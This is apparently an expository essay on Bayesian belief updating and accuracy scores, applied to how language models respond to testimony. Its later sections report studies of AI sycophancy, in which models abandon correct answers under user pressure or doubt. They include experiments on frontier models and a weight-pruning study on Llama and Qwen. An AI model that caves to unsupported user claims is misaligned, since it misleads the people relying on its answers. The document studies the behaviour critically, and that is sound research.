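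The assistant judged the broad claim by averaging over two possible faults, one of which would have produced more warnings than the real one does. Its credence in the specific truth, a network fault, does rise on average, from 0.333 to 0.336. The guarantee applies to the hypothesis that fully describes how the evidence arises, but not necessarily to every claim that follows from it. Many claims that people put to chatbots are broad in this way, so even a researcher who grades with the log score can find that correct updates make beliefs slightly less accurate on average.

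Credence in a falsehood can also rise. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and an agent gives equal credence to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. After one toss, its average credence rises from 0.33 to 0.39 in the true value, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in the false value 0.5. Its average credence in 0.1 falls, because that value fits the evidence much worse. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, found cases of repeated coin tosses in which the average credence in a false hypothesis goes up and down many times. For a wide class of statistical models, they proved that it eventually keeps falling, at a roughly exponential rate.

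### Ruling out a false answer

In the coin example, evidence against one falsehood strengthened another. Philosophers disagree about whether this can make an agent's beliefs less accurate overall when its credence in the truth has gone up. Peter Lewis and Don Fallis think it can't, and in 2016 they began to use such cases against the Brier score. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, they imagine a detective with three suspects. Tom is guilty, but the detective's credence in his guilt is only 1/7, compared with 3/7 each for Dick and Harry. New evidence then clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two. The following table adds up the squared errors for all three suspects.

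| Suspect | Credence before | Squared error | Credence after | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom (guilty) | 1/7 | 0.735 | 1/4 | 0.563 |
| Dick | 3/7 | 0.184 | 3/4 | 0.563 |
| Harry | 3/7 | 0.184 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.102 | | 1.125 |

The detective has eliminated an innocent man and become more confident in the truth, but the Brier score has got worse. Tom's part of the score improved. The total rose because of Dick's part, since squaring penalizes one large error more than two medium ones.

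The same thing can happen many times in a row. If there are ten innocent suspects, each three times as probable as Tom, the total starts at 1.03. It rises each time the detective clears one of them, reaches 1.125 when only Tom and Dick remain, and drops to zero when the detective clears Dick. Lewis and Fallis object that scientists make much of their progress by eliminating hypotheses and rarely eliminate every false one. They propose that any measure of accuracy must rate an agent as more accurate after it rules out a falsehood and keeps its other credences in the same ratios.

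The log score of the true hypothesis meets this condition, since it depends only on the credence in Tom's guilt, which went up. But this version of the log score can't support the argument that credences should obey the laws of probability, because a detective who was certain that every suspect was guilty would get a perfect score. Lewis and Fallis report that the usual fixes bring back the elimination problem. They conclude that no measure then in the literature could justify both the laws of probability and conditionalization.

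By the detective's own credences, the evidence about Harry improved the expected Brier score, and conditionalizing on it was rational. One could therefore reply that the detective was unlucky. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, rejects this reply, although he disagrees with Lewis and Fallis. An observer who knows that Tom did it can still ask whether the detective's credences are now more accurate, and a measure of accuracy should give the correct result.

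Dunn's own reply is that ruling out a falsehood can do harm, because some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. Suppose a flight lands at six, in Terminal 2, on Tuesday. A travel assistant has a credence of 0.806 in the correct terminal and the same in the correct day, but only 0.2 in the correct time. It also believes that if the flight does land at six, it is almost certainly a different service that uses another terminal on another day. With the numbers from Dunn's example, when the assistant learns that the flight lands at six, its credences in the correct terminal and the correct day both fall to 0.03.

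The assistant has ruled out a false hypothesis, and its credence in the complete truth has risen from 0.003 to 0.015. But it is now badly wrong about two things it used to be right about. The total Brier score for its answers about the time, the terminal and the day rises from 0.72 to 1.88. Dunn concludes that Lewis and Fallis's condition is false, and that satisfying it is a fault in the log score.

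He doesn't defend the version of the Brier score that they attacked, either. That version scores the credences in complete descriptions of the flight, regardless of how much each false description gets right. If the flight had really landed at six in Terminal 2 on Wednesday, the same update would have improved the assistant's beliefs about the time and the day and worsened only its belief about the terminal. Yet the score would have risen by the same amount. Dunn recommends giving extra weight to the basic questions, such as the time, the terminal and the day.

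Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) address this question in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* with examples from the history of science. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance then thought to carry light, and found none. Scientists took this to rule out a stationary ether, which left the false theory that the Earth drags the ether along and the true theory that there is no ether. A well-informed physicist might then have had a credence of 0.04 in the true theory and 0.48 in each ether theory before the experiment. Ruling out the stationary ether would have worsened this physicist's Brier score from 1.38 to 1.69. Lewis and colleagues find it absurd to call the experiment a setback.

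Such cases can arise even when the truth wasn't improbable. In 1999 a scientist might have had a credence of 0.42 that autism has environmental causes but that the MMR vaccine isn't one of them, 0.53 that it has no environmental causes, and 0.05 that the vaccine is a cause. Studies then cleared the vaccine. The first hypothesis is true, so the scientist's Brier score would have worsened slightly, from 0.620 to 0.622, even though the most probable hypothesis had started only just above 0.5.

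Dunn's weights help with some of the historical cases. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that childbed fever became less common when doctors washed their hands, and he concluded that particles from corpses caused it. The cause was microbes, but he was right that hands carried the disease. His update seemed to be a setback, but it counts as progress if extra weight goes to whether the disease is carried on hands and whether it is microbial.

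The weights don't help with Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment, which led scientists to reject Newton's theory that light consists of particles in favour of the theory that it is a wave. In fact, light comes in discrete units and also behaves like a wave. By Lewis and colleagues' figures, a typical scientist's credence that light obeys a wave equation would have risen from 0.78 to 0.975, while the credence that it comes in discrete units would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.025. They count this as clear progress that the weighted score misses. The progress is less clear than that, because both claims are true and it seems reasonable to call the fall in the second credence a loss.

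The right measure may depend on what someone needs the beliefs for. If the police arrest anyone whose guilt is more than 70% probable, clearing Harry leads them to arrest Dick, who is innocent. If they keep investigating instead, clearing Harry saves them from wasting time on him. We can't say whether a single update moves toward or away from the truth until we have chosen a score and the questions to score.

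### True statements that lead away from the truth

Theories of all-or-nothing belief have a similar problem. Ilkka Niiniluoto asked whether an agent that obeys the AGM postulates gets closer to the truth. Philosophers call a theory's closeness to the whole truth its truthlikeness or verisimilitude. Truthlikeness differs from truth. For example, "there are between 1 and 1,000 planets" is true but uninformative, while "there are 10 planets" is false but close.

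Learning something true can move a belief further from the truth. Niiniluoto's *Belief Revision and Truthlikeness* gives an example from when astronomers still counted nine planets. Suppose an agent believes that there are 19 planets, then receives the true information that there are either 9 or 20. If it follows AGM and ranks possibilities by their distance from its old belief, it will conclude that there are 20, which is further from the truth than 19.

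Learning a true statement can take an agent further from the truth even when the statement doesn't contradict its beliefs. If there are 9 planets, an agent that believes there are 10 or 20 and learns that there are 9 or 20 will conclude that there are 20. Niiniluoto proved that if the agent's existing beliefs and the new statement are all true, adding the statement never takes the agent further from the truth by his measure. This guarantee doesn't hold if any of the existing beliefs is false.

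Cevolani, Crupi and Festa (2011), in *Verisimilitude and Belief Change for Conjunctive Theories*, found a large class of cases in which true information does help. They consider agents whose beliefs form a list of separate claims, such as "the flight lands at six" and "it uses Terminal 2", with no logical connections between them. If there are n basic questions, they measure truthlikeness as

(number of true claims ÷ n) − φ × (number of false claims ÷ n)

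where φ is a positive number that sets how much a false claim costs compared with the value of a true one. If such an agent revises its list by a set of claims that are all true, and at least one is new to it, the list always becomes more truthlike. If the claims are all false, it always becomes less truthlike. Niiniluoto's counterexamples don't arise here because "9 or 20" is not a list of separate claims.

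Mixtures of true and false claims are less predictable, and a mostly true source can still move a well-informed model further from the truth. A model might accept three true claims about a subject with ten basic questions, then read a document that repeats all three and adds a false one. With φ set to 1, the document has a truthlikeness of 0.2, which is better than saying nothing. But the model already knew the true part, so if it accepts the document, its own truthlikeness falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Cevolani and colleagues prove that when an input doesn't conflict with the agent's beliefs, its effect depends only on the part that is new.

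Correct updates are also guaranteed to bring a theory about what is possible closer to the truth. For example, suppose a sealed box of wires connects switches to light bulbs, and a theory lists the combinations of switches and lights that can occur. An experimenter adds each combination she observes and crosses out each one a well-established law forbids. If her observations and laws are correct, every change to the list removes an error and brings the theory closer to the truth.

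A single true statement can move an agent's beliefs away from the truth, and a long series of true statements can correct this only under some revision methods. *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (2011) looks for conditions under which a series of true inputs eventually leads an agent to settle on true beliefs, which implies that truthfulness alone may not be enough. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (2019) examines whether each of three methods for revising a plausibility ranking can learn everything that is learnable in principle. Two of them can under suitable conditions: conditioning, which deletes the possible worlds that an observation rules out, and lexicographic revision, which moves every world that fits the observation above every world that doesn't.

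### When evidence can correct a bad prior

Bayesians have convergence theorems of the same kind, including one by the mathematician Joseph Doob. As Hart and Rinott state it, an agent's credence in the true hypothesis converges to 1 with probability 1 if the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, and each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of results.

Credences can converge on the truth quickly. Suppose a model has a credence of only 0.001 in a true claim and receives independent reports about it. Each report supports the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so a supporting report multiplies the odds by 4 and an opposing one divides them by 4. Out of 20 reports, about 16 will support the claim and 4 will oppose it. Together they multiply the odds by 4 to the power of 12, or about 17 million, which raises the credence to 0.9999. A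 second model that started at 0.6 would end with almost the same credence.

Evidence can overcome a very small prior but not a prior of zero. If the model starts with a credence of one in a billion, about 25 such reports will typically bring it to even odds. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is zero. An agent that is certain of a falsehood has the same problem, because its credence in the truth is zero. So does an agent that has not considered the true hypothesis, which is probably more common than a credence of exactly zero.

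Wrong likelihoods are more dangerous, as in the earlier case of the faulty search tool. The proof that the truth gains on average assumes that the agent's likelihood, P(E | T), matches the real frequency of the evidence when T is true. If the two differ, the average gain can be negative. In the coding example, the assistant believes that working code fails the test 10% of the time. If the real figure is above about 14%, updating by Bayes' rule lowers the assistant's average log score when the function works. At 50%, the average falls from −0.105 to −0.374.

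Treating copies as independent reports is a common form of this error. Suppose a false claim has a prior of 0.001, and ten websites repeat it from a single source. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the model counts them separately, it multiplies the odds by about a million and ends with a credence of 0.999. If it counts them as one report, it ends with a credence of 0.004. When the model counts copies separately, more copies make it more confident in the false claim.

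An agent can sometimes tell from absurd conclusions that its likelihoods are wrong. *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, argues that one can always find a weakness in a Bayesian model that produces a clearly bad prediction. The post treats this as acceptable as long as statisticians then improve the model. Improving the model goes beyond conditionalizing because it changes the likelihoods, which conditionalizing takes as given.

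An agent also can't rely on its present credences to correct a past mistake. Lewis and Fallis mention an objection by Blackwell and Drucker, who consider an agent that realizes it updated wrongly. Suppose the model above rereads the ten websites and notices that they all cite the same source. It has received no new text, and judged by its present credence of 0.999, dropping to 0.004 would greatly lower its expected accuracy. To fix the error, it has to go back to its original prior and work through the evidence again.

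## How far should a model move when the only evidence is that someone says so?

A user who writes "I think the answer is B" without giving a reason still supplies some evidence, because most people are more likely to say something when it is true. Philosophers call this testimony. Its likelihood ratio depends on how often the speaker is right and what the speaker tends to say when mistaken, so a model has to estimate both.

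### What an assertion is worth

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. It says "yes" with probability 0.80 if the answer is yes and 0.20 if the answer is no, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 4. A model with a credence of 0.50 in "yes" should move to 0.80, and a model with a credence of 0.10 should move to 0.31.

The same source is far more informative on a question with ten options. Suppose it is still right 80% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options. If B is right, the source says B with probability 0.80. If another option is right, it says B with probability 0.20 ÷ 9, or about 0.022. The ratio is now 36, because when B is wrong, a mistaken source chooses it only one time in nine.

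| How often the source is right | Ratio, yes-or-no question | Ratio, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |

A source that is right half the time is worthless on yes-or-no questions but is good evidence on questions with ten options. The ten-option figures depend on wrong answers being spread across the options. If everyone who gets a question wrong picks the same tempting option, a source that is right 80% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of only 4 when it names that option.

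These ratios imply that a model should switch to a source's answer when the source is more reliable than the model is confident. Suppose a model has a credence of c in its own answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine options, and a source that is right with probability r names one of those nine. After the update, the source's answer has a weight of r × (1 − c) ÷ 9 and the model's own answer has a weight of c × (1 − r) ÷ 9, so the source's answer has the greater weight exactly when r is greater than c. If a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, a model that is 95% sure should keep its answer, and a model that is 85% sure should switch.

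A witness's accuracy rate can mislead on its own. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that a witness's reliability could mean the probability that a statement is true if the witness asserts it, or the probability that the witness asserts it if it is true. Someone who says "yes" to everything is right 80% of the time on a quiz where 80% of the answers are yes, but they would say "yes" whether or not it was the right answer, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

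### Doubts, repetitions and copies

"Are you sure?" is usually weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because people ask it about right answers too. If users ask it after 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 against the answer, and a model's credence in its answer should fall from 0.90 to 0.86. If a user asks it after every answer, the credence shouldn't change.

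The question would be stronger evidence of a mistake if it came from a teacher who asks it after 40% of wrong answers and only 4% of right ones. The model's credence in its answer should then fall from 0.90 to 0.47. On a ten-option question it should still give the same answer, because the teacher's doubt doesn't favour any particular alternative and the other nine options share the remaining 0.53. But the model has good reason to check its work or admit that it is unsure.

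Repeating a claim adds little evidence for a similar reason. Suppose 90% of users who are right repeat themselves when a model disagrees, and so do 80% of users who are wrong. The repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125. Repetition would be stronger evidence if the user had first read the model's reasons and such reasons usually persuade people who are mistaken.

As with the ten websites that repeated a single source, a source that copies another adds no evidence. If two sources are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their agreement should raise a credence from 0.50 to 0.94 if they are independent, but only to 0.80 if the second copied the first. Often a model can't tell which is the case. If there is a 50% chance that the second source copied, both say "yes" with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 when the answer is yes and 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 when it is no. The likelihood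 ratio is therefore 6, which should raise the credence from 0.50 to 0.86.

### Combining two opinions

Sometimes a speaker reports a credence and not just an answer. Suppose two people start with an even prior, gather independent evidence, and each reach a credence of 0.70. Because the prior was even, each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33. When they share their credences, they should multiply the two ratios, which gives odds of about 5.44 and a credence of about 0.84. Averaging would leave them both at 0.70, ignoring the additional evidence each gets from the other.

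Easwaran and colleagues propose this multiplication as a general shortcut for cases where full Bayesian updating is too demanding. For two people with credences p and q, the rule is:

new credence = pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Averaging the two probabilities is a popular answer to disagreement between equally competent people. When one is at 0.70 and the other at 0.30, averaging and multiplying their odds both give 0.50. The two methods give different results when both people lean the same way. In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in a dosage, and an equally qualified colleague who worked it out independently is 96% confident. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident after hearing a second opinion that supports her, while multiplying the odds would raise her confidence to just over 99.8%.

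The result of averaging also depends on the order of the conversations. Someone at 0.3 who meets one person at 0.5 and then another at 0.8, and averages each time, ends at 0.60. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 0.525. With multiplication, she ends at 0.63 either way.

Under the multiplication rule, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends on the difference between the two sides' totals, not the proportion. If jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, ten unanimous votes are exactly as strong as 1,010 votes against 1,000, because each pair of opposing votes cancels out.

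All this assumes that the opinions rest on separate evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California who each have a credence of 0.8 that Saturday will be sunny, because 80% of days there are. Multiplying their odds would give 0.98, but that would count the same fact three times. The friends should instead count the shared odds once and multiply them only by the factor that each person's own evidence adds. If two of the friends then consult independent forecasts and each raise their credence to 0.9, the third should move to 0.95. If only one consults a forecast, and otherwise knows exactly what the third knows, the third should adopt that friend's 0.9.

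People who talk to each other can create the same problem. Suppose three people have independent credences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which combine to 0.90. If the two at 0.6 talk first, each rises to 0.69. If the person at 0.8 then meets them both and treats them as independent, she reaches 0.95, as if she had met four people at 0.6. For partly dependent opinions, the paper suggests giving each one less weight. If five people count as only three independent ones, you raise each person's odds to the power of 3/5. Five credences of 0.7 then combine to 0.93 instead of 0.99. Two copies of one language model that have read the same text would need an even larger discount, since they share most of their errors.

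The result also depends on how many options you apply the rule to. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice gives a credence of 0.5 each to April 8 and April 9. If you treat "April 8 or not" as a yes-or-no question, her 0.5 looks uninformative and your credence in April 8 stays at 1/365. If you apply the rule to all 365 days, that credence correctly moves to 0.5.

Multiplying works especially well for opinions about an unknown chance, such as how often a bent coin lands heads. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a result by Franz Dietrich that in such cases the rule effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. For example, one person might have seen 7 heads in 10 tosses and another 12 in 20. If both began by treating every possible chance as equally likely, multiplying their credences gives those of someone who saw 19 heads in 30, without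 either having to describe the tosses to the other.

### When must two people agree?

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents who start from the same prior and update by Bayes' rule must have the same credence in a statement if their credences are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Merely knowing each other's credences isn't enough to make two people agree. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random. Mina learns whether it is in the lower or upper half, Omar learns only whether it is 4, and both know what the other can learn. If the number is 1, Mina's credence that it is 1 or 4 is 1/2, and Omar's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, yet they disagree.

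They will agree once they talk. When Omar announces 1/3, it becomes common knowledge that the number isn't 4. If the number were 3, Mina would now know it, and her credence would drop to 0. She announces 1/2 again, so Omar rules out 3 and moves to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement if the number of possibilities is finite.

People can agree in this way and still leave evidence unused. Suppose Mina and Omar each see a different one of two fair coin tosses and want to know whether the coins match. Each announces a probability of 1/2, and repeating these announcements will never change it, although they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw. This is one reason for a model to ask a user for evidence as well as an opinion.

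Aumann's theorem requires both sides of a disagreement to move, each by as much as the other's opinion is worth as evidence, so it doesn't justify a model simply adopting a user's view. The theorem also assumes that both sides start from the same prior and follow Bayes' rule. A user and a chatbot rarely share a prior, and neither follows the rule exactly, so they can keep disagreeing without either being irrational.

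### Do models respond to the source?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether language models treat assertions as evidence. They gave four frontier models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and counted how often the model adopted it. To make the wrong option tempting, they chose the one that Llama 3.3 70B ranked as most plausible.

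They varied who endorsed the wrong option: the user, a friend of the user or someone else with no expertise, an expert, a textbook or similar reference, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model called. Models followed all of these to some extent. Credible sources moved them far more often than the user did, and the user moved them somewhat more often than a third party with no expertise. BASIL also compares the user with such a third party. Most models moved nearly as much when the user only reported the tool's result as when they called the tool themselves.

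In another test, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. Models followed the source more often when this figure was higher, as they should. With ten options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, these accuracies correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.25, 9 and 81. The true ratios would be lower here because the researchers had picked a tempting wrong option.

In another test, the user and a source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, and the two options were swapped for balance. When models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. Sycophancy alone would have produced the opposite result.

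Shapira and colleagues tested whether models also agree with users because the users will see the answer. A user's false claim moved the models by about the same amount whether they were told that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that the score depended only on being correct. To check that the models had understood who would see the answer, they added comprehension questions and a small game in which the best choice depended on who would see it.

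This is good evidence against the idea that models agree strategically to win over whoever is watching, but weaker evidence against the idea that training on human approval caused the behaviour. A model that learned to agree with users during training might still do so when no user is present.

### Following users and following sources

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often each model adopted an answer when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the endorsed one was right.

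| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead, but Opus 5 was also reluctant to accept corrections from good sources. Its odds of adopting an answer were only about 1.4 times as high when a credible source endorsed it as when the user did, compared with about 14 times for Sonnet 5. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference, because a model that always adopted the endorsed answer and one that never did would both finish with half of the questions right.

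The researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that mentioned only the user. These prompts made models less likely to adopt the source's answers as well as the user's, and the two drops correlated at 0.87 across the frontier models. A model's confidence in its first answer could explain why some models rarely adopt anyone's answer, but not why an instruction about users makes the same model less likely to adopt a textbook's.

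### Was the update warranted?

Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge an update by the support available when the model makes it. If we judged it by its outcome, we would be blaming the model for not using information it didn't have.

A simple case supports this argument. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of its answers and right about 80% of them, while a professor is right about 90%. If errors are evenly spread, the model should follow the professor whenever they disagree, which will raise its accuracy from 80% to 90%. Now suppose a researcher tests the model only on questions where it was right and the professor was wrong. The model will give up every correct answer and score zero, so judging it by outcomes on this test would make the best possible policy look like the worst.

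But the available support includes the model's own credence as well as the description of the source. If the source had a 90% record, a model should have kept its answer if it was 95% sure and followed the source if it was 60% sure. The frontier experiments recorded only answers, so we can't tell how many of the adoptions were mistakes. The support also includes what the model could easily check. If a professor says that 17 × 23 is 401, a model that can multiply has decisive evidence that the professor is wrong.

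A model that learns that textbooks are wrong half the time, as the ones in this test were, should trust them less from then on. A single wrong answer doesn't show that trusting a textbook was a mistake.

Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as an ideal. They don't propose a universal rule for how much weight to give each speaker, and they note that in ordinary conversation no one knows exactly how informative a speaker is. Their claim that models give users too much weight is based on clear cases, such as a user who states something plainly false without support.

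### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

If a model uses the same internal process to follow users and to follow sources, damaging its tendency to follow users should also damage its tendency to follow sources, and vice versa. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 prompts in which it gave up a correct answer because a user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely these responses would become if they set it to zero. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 others with the largest estimated effect, out of billions.

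On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57% to 38%, and Qwen's from 51% to 29%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Both models kept most of their general abilities, including learning the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples.

Both also became less responsive to reliable sources, although none of the 512 prompts had mentioned one. The table below shows how much the log odds of the correct answer rose when someone asserted it to a model that had been wrong.

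| Who asserted the correct answer | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The researchers count the smaller shifts as a loss of useful updating, but a model can also update too much in the right direction. These questions had four or five options, so a source that is right 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly across the other options, should raise the log odds by only 3.3 to 3.6. A shift of 5.91 would be warranted only if the user were right about 99% of the time. By this standard, the original Llama overreacted to everyone. The pruned one responded to reliable sources by roughly the right amount but still failed to distinguish them from users. Token probabilities in such models are often extreme, so the exact sizes of these shifts deserve some caution.

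In the same experiment, when a user wrote "I don't think [this option] is correct" about Llama's correct answer, the log odds of that answer fell by 3.33, which divides its odds by about 28. When the doubted answer was wrong, its log odds fell by only 1.59, a factor of about 5. Qwen's log odds also fell more after mistaken doubts than after justified ones. The correct and wrong answers came from different questions, so the model's initial confidence may explain part of the gap, but no plausible likelihood ratio for an unexplained doubt is as high as 28.

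Finally, the researchers selected 1,000 weights again, using only prompts in which a model followed a reliable source. Between 30% and 39% of these weights had also been selected for sycophancy. The overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, but only about 1% for weights selected for recalling facts. Sycophancy and following a reliable source therefore depend on some of the same weights in these models, but not all, so training might be able to separate them.

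### Distance, ownership and numbers

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied what makes models change their judgments when there is no agreed right answer. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and asked for a judgment on a scale from 1 to 7. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a different position.

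When an argument was for a position one or two steps from their own, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap, but at four or more steps they closed only 7% to 24%. The newer models' shifts tended to stay large over a greater distance and then drop more sharply. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and shifted most toward positions four steps away. Adjusting for the arguments' quality changed the effect of distance by at most 19%, so weaker arguments for distant positions didn't explain the pattern.

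In a second study, Wang and Koch gave models a position they hadn't chosen and varied whom the prompt attributed it to. GPT-4o preferred that position 91% of the time when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The attribution affected the five newer models much less. For GPT-5.4, the gap between positions attributed to itself and to another AI was only 5 percentage points.

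A model should usually give little weight to its own earlier answer. If it had the same information then, that answer is close to being a copied source. The answer could deserve more weight if the model had reasoned for longer or seen a document no longer in its context. But it shouldn't outweigh the model's present judgment merely because the prompt includes the word "your", which Wang and Koch found responsible for the effect.

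Their third study placed a model in a discussion with three peers, copies of the same model arguing for assigned positions. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two weakest models, lost confidence steadily as more peers opposed them. The five stronger models held their position against a two-to-one majority, and some gave way only when all three peers opposed them. Three of the five were most confident when one peer supported them and two opposed them, even more than when all three agreed.

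Wang and Koch interpret the stronger models' behaviour as independence, and add that the number of people who hold a view is not evidence for it. That second claim is too strong for factual questions. If peers are independent and usually right, each additional one should shift the log odds by the same amount, so the weaker models' steady response has roughly the right shape. If the peers are copies of one model, their number should hardly matter. Neither assumption explains why a model would become more confident when two of its three supporters changed sides, unless the supporters' arguments were so poor that they counted against the view they defended.

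Agreement between people is also weaker evidence when they resemble one another. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes experiments in which models adopted wrong answers more often from sources with an identity similar to their own. If similar sources tend to make similar mistakes, a model should instead give more weight to agreement from dissimilar ones.

### Can it be rational to discount a distant claim?

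Wang and Koch say that a claim's distance from a model's current beliefs is not in itself an epistemic reason to resist it, because a distant claim may be correct. A low prior already makes the model slow to accept an improbable claim. If the claim's likelihood ratio is 4, its odds should still go up by a factor of 4. We should discount distant claims further only if we have reason to think their likelihood ratios are lower.

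A Bayesian who doesn't fully trust a source gives less weight to messages that an honest sender would rarely write. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) compares a text asking for money from a relative with one from an acquaintance. In the example, the relative asks with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and the acquaintance asks with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not. Each request is twice as likely if the sender is in need, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the text comes from a scammer, who always asks. The relative's request still has a ratio of 1.97, but the acquaintance's falls to 1.01, because nearly all such messages would be scams.

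The same reasoning can limit how far a model should move. Suppose a model expects tomorrow's temperature in Boston to be 20°C, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A website works with probability 0.9, in which case its forecasts are as accurate as the model's own. Otherwise it is broken and shows a random number between −50 and 50.

| Website's forecast | Probability that the website is sound | Model's new estimate |
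|---|---|---|
| 22°C | 0.99 | 21.0°C |
| 26°C | 0.93 | 22.8°C |
| 30°C | 0.20 | 21.0°C |
| 40°C | Almost 0 | 20.0°C |

The model moves further as the forecast gets further from its own estimate, but only up to a point. Beyond that, a broken website explains the forecast better than a surprising temperature does. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) found a similar curve in a simulation with language models. The chance that a model changed its opinion rose with distance, peaked at a distance of 0.4 to 0.6 out of a possible 2, and then fell. However, after a message from the opposite side, models moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases. Distrust of an unreliable source explains why a model would keep its opinion, but not why it would move away from the message.

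A model's responses can resemble the rational curve for reasons other than distrust. If distrust is the reason, the limit should depend on the model's background information. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a design that could test this, with claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. The researchers vary the claimed temperature and the reliability of the source, and they also tell the model about a heatwave or a cold snap. A model that rejected 30°C as implausible should accept it more readily when told there is a heatwave, even though the claim and the source are the same.

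This defence doesn't fit the moral dilemmas well. Wang and Koch gave the models arguments, which they could judge on their merits, and the dilemmas had no agreed answers, so a speaker couldn't have a record of being right about them. When Wang and Koch repeated the distance test on 17 factual questions, three of the four models they tested showed no significant effect of distance, and one, Qwen-3.7-Max, didn't move toward the false position at all. With so few questions, this is only tentative evidence that the pattern is specific to moral judgment.

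Noor and Yang show that discounting distant claims leads to a form of confirmation bias, since an agent distrusts sources that contradict it. If the model's forecast for Boston is badly wrong, it will dismiss the first website that says 30°C, but it should not dismiss the third. Broken websites would hardly ever show the same number by chance, so three independent forecasts of 30°C should move the estimate to about 27.4°C. If the second and third websites copied the first, the estimate should stay at 21.0°C.

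## How can updates be checked when the right answer is unknown?

In the Boston forecast example, we could work out how much the model should revise its belief because we had assumed how often the website was broken. We rarely have such figures for users or documents, and a moral dilemma may have no right answer to compare with. Researchers can still test updates in two ways. They can ask a model for its prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior these imply, and compare it with the posterior the model gives. They can also collect many updates and look for patterns that a Bayesian would not produce.

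### Five questions about one update

Atwell and colleagues use the first method in BASIL. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they ask a model for five probabilities:

- the prior, P(X)
- the probability of the evidence, P(E)
- the posterior, P(X | E)
- the likelihood, P(E | X)
- the likelihood if X is false, P(E | not X)

They then apply Bayes' rule to the prior and the two likelihoods to get the posterior that the model's own answers imply. This calculation doesn't use the model's figure for P(E), because the prior and the likelihoods already determine what P(E) should be.

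Suppose a model reads the first half of a negotiation and assigns a credence of 0.40 to a deal. It also assigns a probability of 0.60 to the buyer raising her offer if there is going to be a deal, and 0.20 if there isn't. Once the buyer raises her offer, these probabilities imply a posterior of 0.24 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.67. If the model reports 0.80 instead, it has overreacted by its own standards, because its earlier answers imply a likelihood ratio of 3 and it updated as if the ratio were 6.

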